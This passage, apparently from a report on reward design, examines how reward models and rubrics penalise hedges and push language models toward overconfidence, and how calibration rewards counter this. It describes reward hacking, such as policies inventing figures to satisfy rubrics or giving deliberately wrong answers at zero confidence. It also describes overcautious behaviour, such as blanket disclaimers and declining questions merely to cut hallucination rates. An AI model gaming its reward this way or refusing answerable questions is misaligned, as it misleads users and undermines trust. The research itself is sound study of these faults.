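The bias against hedges predates rubric-based rewards. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with an expression of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and −1.86 for statements with an expression of doubt. The reward model therefore scored answers highest when they made no comment on certainty, not when they were emphatically confident.

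Human preferences are a likely source of this bias. In the comparisons that trained the reward model, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. K2's critic was also trained on preference data before reinforcement learning began, so it may have been biased against hedges before it was given any criteria.

More recent reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and the one that led RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They took right and wrong answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some of them. A good reward model should rank the answers in this order:

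right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

All five models reversed the end of this ranking, preferring unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also reduced their accuracy at choosing it over an unhedged wrong one, by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues partly corrected the bias against hedging by finding the direction in each reward model's internal representations that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removing it. Each model then scored plain wording higher where it had ranked the right answer first, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked the wrong answer first. The models' representations apparently contained some information about when they were likely to be wrong, which the bias had hidden. The same kind of correction worked poorly for sycophancy, which is another reason to treat flattery and overconfidence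 as separate faults.

Reward models also respond to confidence expressed in numbers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Leng and others in which otherwise identical responses scored higher when they ended with a higher stated confidence.

These experiments tested reward models, which have no written criteria. The evidence about language models acting as judges is older. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), every judge tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for including phrases about certainty, and more heavily if those phrases expressed doubt. Today's judges are much more capable and may be less biased. A rubric could also reward justified doubt, if its writer includes that criterion.

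### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

A language model often writes the rubric, and it can turn a user's demand for certainty into a criterion. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with 169 tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. The honest response is to explain why the documents don't support one.

One task requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for avoiding hedges and 20 for answering 0.0%. The rubric justified 0.0% by the lack of trials, so it treated missing evidence as evidence that the drug doesn't work. A response that answered 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest response that said the documents provide no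 way to estimate the probability scored 36.

For each task, one model wrote a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then wrote a response to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside a prepared honest response. Opus 5 checked the first response against a certificate, which lists the claims that the documents do and don't allow. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if that response broke the certificate's rules and scored at least as well as the honest one.

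They ran eleven rubric writers on 150 tasks. They also reported results for 45 especially hard tasks, on which at least two of three reference models had already written exploitable rubrics. The table shows how often the rubrics were exploitable for six of the writers and two fixed comparisons, in per cent:

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 36 |
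| GPT-5.6-sol | 10 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 | 82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98 |
| General rubric that rewards decisiveness and penalises hedging | – | 64 |
| Rubric based on the certificate | – | 0 |

Most generated rubrics therefore rewarded honesty on the full set, though even the best writer's rubrics failed on about one task in twelve. On the hard tasks, rubrics from seven of the eleven writers did no better than the general rubric that penalises hedging. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a specific criterion, such as "state the threshold", exactly which unsupported claim to make. The last rubric's score of zero is less impressive than it looks, because the rubric and the test of honesty came from the same certificate.

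Rubrics from three Claude models were never exploited when a question rested on a false premise, but they were exploited 52–60% of the time when the documents contained too little evidence. These models seem better at recognising a false claim in a question than at recognising that there is too little evidence to answer it.

The researchers tried to get better rubrics by telling three models to make sure the rubric rewarded faithful handling of the evidence. On the hard tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's improvement was statistically significant, and only before correcting for multiple comparisons.

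The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks the responses. The researchers used the same 45 rubrics by Opus 5 and the same attacks by GPT-5.5, and changed only the checker. The measured rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol.

Rubrics performed much better when nobody was trying to exploit them. Claude Opus wrote rubrics for 18 of the hard tasks, and Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubric. On 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the highest-scoring answer was always honest. On the other five, none of Sonnet's answers was honest. Choosing the highest-scoring answer led to a violation 27.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a random choice.

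Reinforcement learning optimizes against a rubric more strongly than choosing among five answers does, because the policy can learn from any invented figure that happens to score well. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results show an incentive to invent figures but not how quickly a policy would learn to do so.

A developer could easily miss the incentive in testing. In 36 checks on questions that the documents did answer, the general rubric that penalises hedging never scored an unnecessary refusal or a confident wrong answer above the correct one. Criteria like K2's could look harmless on ordinary questions and reward overconfidence only where the honest answer is "nobody knows".

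### False answers and unexpressed doubt

Published tests of Kimi models mostly measure false answers. Overconfidence also depends on whether a model expresses doubt, since a model can suitably hedge a wrong answer or state a lucky guess as fact.

*Kimi K2* reports 31.0% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4.1. The score doesn't show whether K2 guessed or declined to answer on the other 69%. K2 seldom made things up when it was given documents. Automated judges found unsupported content in 1.1% of its summaries, and in 7.4% of its responses on a separate test of answers based on retrieved documents. Moonshot gives no calibration figure.

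Later tests do distinguish guessing from declining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. The instructions tell models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

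The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give a fully correct one. This is separate from how much the model knows. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% wrongly.

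On this benchmark, the early Kimi models answered many questions correctly but guessed too readily. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, was among the most accurate models with published weights. But Llama 3.1 405B, an older and smaller model from Meta, scored higher than the K2 models on an overall index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Llama's hallucination rate was 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

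Kimi's rate then fell sharply. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* reports that, of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, K2.5 gave a false answer to 64.6% and K2.6 to 39.26%, close to the 36.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Moonshot hasn't disclosed what it changed in training, so the improvement could have come from new rubrics or from something else. K2.5 already used several alternative rubrics, which evidently weren't enough to prevent frequent guessing.

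The best models now do much better. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for versions of Gemini 4, though on a revised test. Moonshot has also released newer models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to NC-Bench's *MoonshotAI* page.

None of these figures measures how Kimi models express doubt. The benchmark's instructions are to give just the answer, so a model can answer or decline but has little opportunity to say "probably". A model might decline often on this test and still sound too certain in conversation.

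#### Testing for missing hedges

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, none of them a Kimi model, 142 factual questions. They recorded whether each answer contained a hedge, without asking the models to state their confidence. Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Most of these unhedged errors were plain statements, and only 2.1% of all wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely".

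In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plainly stated answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty. A criterion that removes hedges can therefore mislead people by making a model seem more certain, even if it adds no confident language.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with an essential detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed who the question was about, and the share of wrong answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions, compared with 22.3% for the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing information or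 stated an assumption in only 5.7% of their answers to the incomplete questions.

The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The five models also had different training, so these results show that unexpressed doubt is common, but not that rubrics caused it.

### When criteria ask for caution

A criterion can also push a model towards too much caution. Suppose a developer adds "acknowledges uncertainty" to the rubric, and the judge gives an extra 0.3 to any response with a hedge, whether the answer is 95% or 55% likely to be right. The model then learns to hedge everything. In the example with 200 answers, the reader again can't tell which 100 to check.

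Most criteria reward the presence of something, so a model can easily earn points by adding disclaimers. This leads to boilerplate such as "She would owe you $6,749.18, but please consult a qualified financial adviser." The medical model Mahmoud and colleagues trained learned to meet many more of the criteria that ask for disclaimers, but a panel rated its responses slightly less safe than the original model's.

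It is less clear how often generated rubrics favour unwarranted caution over a correct answer. Qin and colleagues had three Claude models write rubrics for 48 questions whose answers were in the documents. In all 144 cases, the correct answer scored higher than a polished refusal that claimed the evidence was insufficient. But the refusals were written in advance, without knowledge of the rubric. When the researchers asked a model to write refusals that would exploit a particular rubric, it declined in 11 of 36 cases and gave the correct answer instead. The 25 refusals it did write all failed to exploit the rubric.

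Benchmarks can also reward caution. A model that declined every question in AA-Omniscience would have a hallucination rate of zero. It would score 0 on the overall index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original comparison. No model came close to declining every question, but training a model only to reduce its hallucination rate would encourage it to stop answering.

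Criteria that penalise overconfident claims can also fail to penalise overconfident denials. In an early version of ImpossibleRubrics, one certificate prohibited the unsupported claim that vitamin D reduces mortality but counted "No, it does not reduce mortality" as honest, although the evidence was too weak for either conclusion. The researchers rewrote the certificate to prohibit overconfidence in both directions. A rubric that rewards scepticism likewise needs to penalise unsupported denials.

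### Do hedges tell the reader anything?

Moonshot's reason for penalising hedges has some support. If a model adds "I might be wrong" to every answer, the phrase adds length but no information about any particular answer. Hedges that vary from answer to answer can also be poor guides to whether an answer is right. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, the wording of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

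The choice of hedge may be even less informative. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model uses phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" consistently, even if its meanings differ from people's. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked the same question several more times and calculated the share of new responses that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each phrase.

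Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, the averages for different phrases were close together and varied by type of task. Most models seemed to rank the phrases fairly consistently, but much of that consistency came from counting unhedged sentences as a phrase. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different tasks was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Whether this model hedges is therefore somewhat informative, but its choice of hedge adds little.

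Part of the difficulty is putting a probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models numerical predictions and asked them to choose descriptions from fixed lists, such as "very likely" or "somewhat uncertain". The models usually made the same choice each time they saw the same numbers, but their choices often didn't match the size of the numbers. Mismatches persisted even when the models received the likelihood and a measure of the uncertainty directly and had nothing to calculate.

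Hedges are a weak sign of error, but still a useful one. Sadi and colleagues found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Someone who can check only some of the answers should therefore start with the hedged ones. A criterion that removes all hedges gets rid of the boilerplate, but also of this guidance about which answers to check first.

Hedges can be much more useful when they match whether the answer is right. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game in which they could rely on an AI's answer or look it up later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. When the AI expressed certainty only if it was right and doubt only if it was wrong, players made the correct decision 97% of the time.

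In two other versions of the game, the AI misjudged its certainty in five of the first 20 questions and was well calibrated for the remaining 30. Once the AI was calibrated, players who had seen needless doubt about right answers recovered completely, making the correct decision 98% of the time, compared with 86% for players who had seen false certainty. Each version had only 25 participants and used only questions about capital cities, so the exact figures may not apply to personal or medical advice. Still, false certainty seems to do more lasting damage than unnecessary hedging, because it also makes people worse at interpreting later answers that are well calibrated.

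## Rewarding uncertainty when it is accurate

In the earlier example, where answers were 95% or 55% likely to be right, the unhedged answer always scored higher because a wrong answer received the same reward with or without a hedge. One way to change this is to let the policy decline to answer and penalize it for wrong answers.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

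p − c(1 − p)

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c and declining to answer scores 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is greater than c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c is 1, 75% when c is 3 and 90% when c is 9. When c is 3, an answer that is 95% likely to be right scores 0.80 on average and one that is 55% likely to be right scores −0.80, so the best policy is to give the first and decline to give the second. When c is 1, the best policy is to give both.

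Without a penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, and any guess beats declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular benchmarks score models this way, so developers who choose models by score end up selecting for guessing. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines.

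No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry might do a lot. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models may well do better.

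### Training a model to decline

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, put the penalty into training. They used GRPO on factual questions, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They also varied the reward for declining, which moves the threshold. If declining earns a, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a test in which the model could consult retrieved documents, in per cent:

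| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for declining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced right ones by 3.7 points. Raising it again to 0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because they score a model by its right answers minus its wrong ones. A developer who gives a wrong answer three times the weight of a right one should prefer 0.5.

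On a set of hard questions that almost no training method enabled a model to answer correctly, the model declined 84.5% of the time and answered the rest wrongly. The model that earned −1 for declining answered nearly all of them wrongly. But a cautious model can also withhold answers it knows. Across four tests without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

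Each of these models has a single threshold built in. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to follow a target given in the prompt, such as answering only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The penalty for a wrong answer rises with the target, from 1 at 50% to 9 at 90%.

An earlier attempt had failed because the model declined to answer about equally often whatever the target. He and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's practice of dividing by the spread of rewards in each group. If a group consists of two wrong answers and two refusals, the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the refusals get 1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that also contain a right answer, and those were rare. The team removed the division and, over the course of training, scaled down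 all the rewards for high targets. This scaling leaves the thresholds unchanged but stops the largest penalties from dominating the updates.

As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Targets were much harder to meet on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points, so it was still answering many questions it should have declined.

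### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Declining is all or nothing, and a user may prefer an answer that is 60% likely to be right to no answer. The policy can instead answer every question and state its confidence. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the true chance of being right is p and the policy states q, the expected loss is

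p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The policy's stated probability affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. At a true chance of 60%, stating 60% gives an expected loss of 0.24, stating 80% gives 0.28 and stating 100% gives 0.40. Understating by 20 points has the same effect as overstating by 20, so stating 40% also gives 0.28. The squaring is essential because if the loss were the plain gap, stating 60% would give an expected loss of 0.48 and stating 100% only 0.40, so the policy would learn to exaggerate.

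Used alone, the Brier score has a perverse solution. A policy that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with 0% confidence, has no loss at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add 1 for a right answer. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right and the policy honestly states p as its confidence, the reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer that is more likely to be right therefore earns more on average, so the policy gains nothing by failing on purpose.

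The balance between the two terms is delicate. If the Brier term counts double, the average becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The policy then does better on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several sources, after removing some of the sources. These are its accuracies, in per cent:

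| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier loss only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Late in training with the faulty rewards, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of attempting an answer. The doubled version did almost no damage on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to about zero on another, so a developer who tested it only on the first set would have missed the failure.

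The Brier reward and the answering threshold are closely related. Suppose the same answer is tested against every threshold t from 0 to 1, and is given only when t is below the stated confidence q. A right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t, so answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Adding up the scores over all thresholds and doubling the total gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward. Tan and colleagues show that a developer can weight the thresholds differently and a model still can't gain, on average, by misstating its confidence. Putting more weight on high thresholds penalizes overstated confidence more than understated confidence, and models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident.

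#### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, again with some sources removed, and tested it on six other sets of questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent and calibration error in percentage points. They calculated calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy.

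| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

On the other tests, training for correctness alone made calibration worse, while RLCR halved the original calibration error. Most of RLCR's improvement came from its reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points.

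Stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. A model that is right 5% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it says "5%" after every answer, but this doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On the other tests, this measure was 0.68 after RLCR and 0.50, the same as chance, after training for correctness alone. Even after RLCR, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

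Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward falls as the two confidences move apart if the answer is right, and as confidence in the reasoning rises if the answer is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six sets of questions from other fields. The calibration error was 50 points after training for correctness alone, 20 with RLCR and 16 with their method. Accuracy was 47.6%, 46.0% and 47.3%, respectively. Their method recovered most of the accuracy RLCR had lost, but the model's stated confidence was still off by 16 points on average, so it is only a rough guide.

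### What carries over to advice

All of these rewards need a known answer, so a developer can use them to calibrate only the factual claims and forecasts behind a recommendation. A forecast that the sister's café will survive can be checked later, but no event will prove "you should lend to her" right or wrong.

The threshold still applies to a rubric. If a true claim gains w points and a false one loses v, adding a doubtful claim raises the expected score when its chance of being true exceeds v/(v + w). With 5 points for a true claim and a penalty of 4 for a false one, the threshold is 44%. It falls to zero if the rubric has no criterion against false claims.

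#### Judges with evidence

The threshold also depends on how many false claims the judge catches. Suppose a false claim loses three times as many points as a true one earns, which sets the threshold at 75%. If the judge misses half of the false claims and credits them as true, the threshold falls to 50%. A judge that can't check facts therefore encourages guessing even when the rubric has a suitable penalty.

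One remedy is to give the judge sources. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two earlier rewards for long factual answers. One splits a response into individual claims, checks each against retrieved evidence and rewards the share that the evidence supports. It also rewards detail and relevance, because otherwise a model could score well by saying very little. The other gives full credit if no claim conflicts with the evidence and no credit otherwise. This second reward is harder to exploit by padding, but it may also discourage useful claims that the retrieved sources contradict.

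Other projects train models to state their confidence within the text. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), the policy attaches a confidence to each sentence. The reward compares these confidences with reference values and adds Brier and correctness terms. *LoVeC* (2025) also trains models to state their confidence in long factual answers, and leaves creative writing to future research.

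#### Criteria that name the doubt

Any disclaimer satisfies the criterion "acknowledges uncertainty", so it is better to specify which uncertainty the response should mention, for example "says that the advice depends on whether the user could afford to lose $6,000". A response that only says "Please consult a financial adviser" would then get no credit.

The certificates that Qin and colleagues wrote for unanswerable questions are a useful template. Each one lists unsupported claims and records why the documents can't support the requested conclusion, what an honest response has to acknowledge and which refusals are acceptable. For the ivermectin question, a criterion based on the certificate could require the response to explain why the documents give no basis for a percentage. But whoever writes the criterion must first know what the evidence leaves open, and models often fail to identify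 this. For medical or financial advice, experts' time is probably best spent identifying these gaps.

Overstating and understating certainty should also be separate criteria. Gaebler and colleagues include overstating certainty among their criteria, and they score opposite faults separately so that a higher score always means more of one behaviour. With a single criterion such as "is appropriately confident", a judge might let opposite faults cancel out. For example, the response "The total is probably about $6,749, and your sister will certainly repay you" understates certainty about the total and overstates it about the repayment. Gaebler and colleagues also tell the grader what to do when a behaviour isn't relevant. By the same logic, a response that only calculates the interest shouldn't lose points for expressing no doubt.

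#### From checkable questions to words

A developer could also train calibration on checkable questions and hope that it carries over to other questions. Some evidence suggests it does. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On SimpleQA, a trivia test, its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer answers right. Mathematics and trivia are very different, so the model had apparently learned something general about judging its own answers. But both have answer keys, and the experiment doesn't show whether such a model would also be more careful on a question without one, such as a question about a sister's café.

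People giving advice also rarely state percentages, so the model has to turn its confidence into words, and readers interpret the same words differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a hedge as a range of probabilities that readers might take from it. Without retraining the model, the method estimates how confident a response sounds, corrects that figure using questions with known answers, looks up hedges that convey the corrected figure and has a language model rewrite the response. This improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used for the correction. The team used AI models in place of human readers to build the list of hedges, so people might understand some of the phrases differently.

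### A rewritten criterion

A criterion in the style of Kimi K2 could keep the ban on flattery and empty disclaimers and still credit useful doubt:

> Do not praise the user or the question without grounds. Do not add disclaimers that would fit any answer. Do not express doubt about what you can calculate or establish, or state as certain what the evidence leaves open. If missing facts could change the advice, name the most important one and say how the advice would change.

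This is an illustration that nobody has tested in training. For scoring, it would be better to split it into items so that the judge can mark each fault and credit justified doubt separately. The table compares it with K2's rules, including the ban on hedges that Moonshot mentions but doesn't print.

| Sentence in the response | K2's rules | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "What a thoughtful question!" | penalised | penalised |
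| "I might be wrong about this." | penalised | penalised |
| "The total is probably about $6,749." | probably penalised | penalised |
| "Your sister will certainly repay you." | no rule against it | penalised |
| "I can't tell whether she can repay you, because you haven't mentioned her other debts. If they are large, lend only what you could give away." | may be penalised | credited |

A policy could exploit the new wording by inventing doubts that sound specific. "If the landlord raises the rent next year, lend her less" names a fact and a consequence, but a similar sentence would fit almost any small business. The policy could also answer every question with a pair of conditions and never recommend anything, which K2's clarity criterion is meant to prevent. Requiring a recommendation based on the facts already given would also help prevent this.

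For the first, a developer could supply the missing fact and generate the answer again, much as counterfactual grading removes the user's opinion. If the response lists the sister's debts as a fact that matters, the advice should differ between a sister with no debts and one who owes $40,000. If it doesn't, the stated doubt had no bearing on the advice and should receive no reward. The test requires at least two more responses for each one graded. A policy might also learn to change its advice whenever a fact it has named is supplied, relevant or not, so the judge would still have to decide whether the fact should matter.
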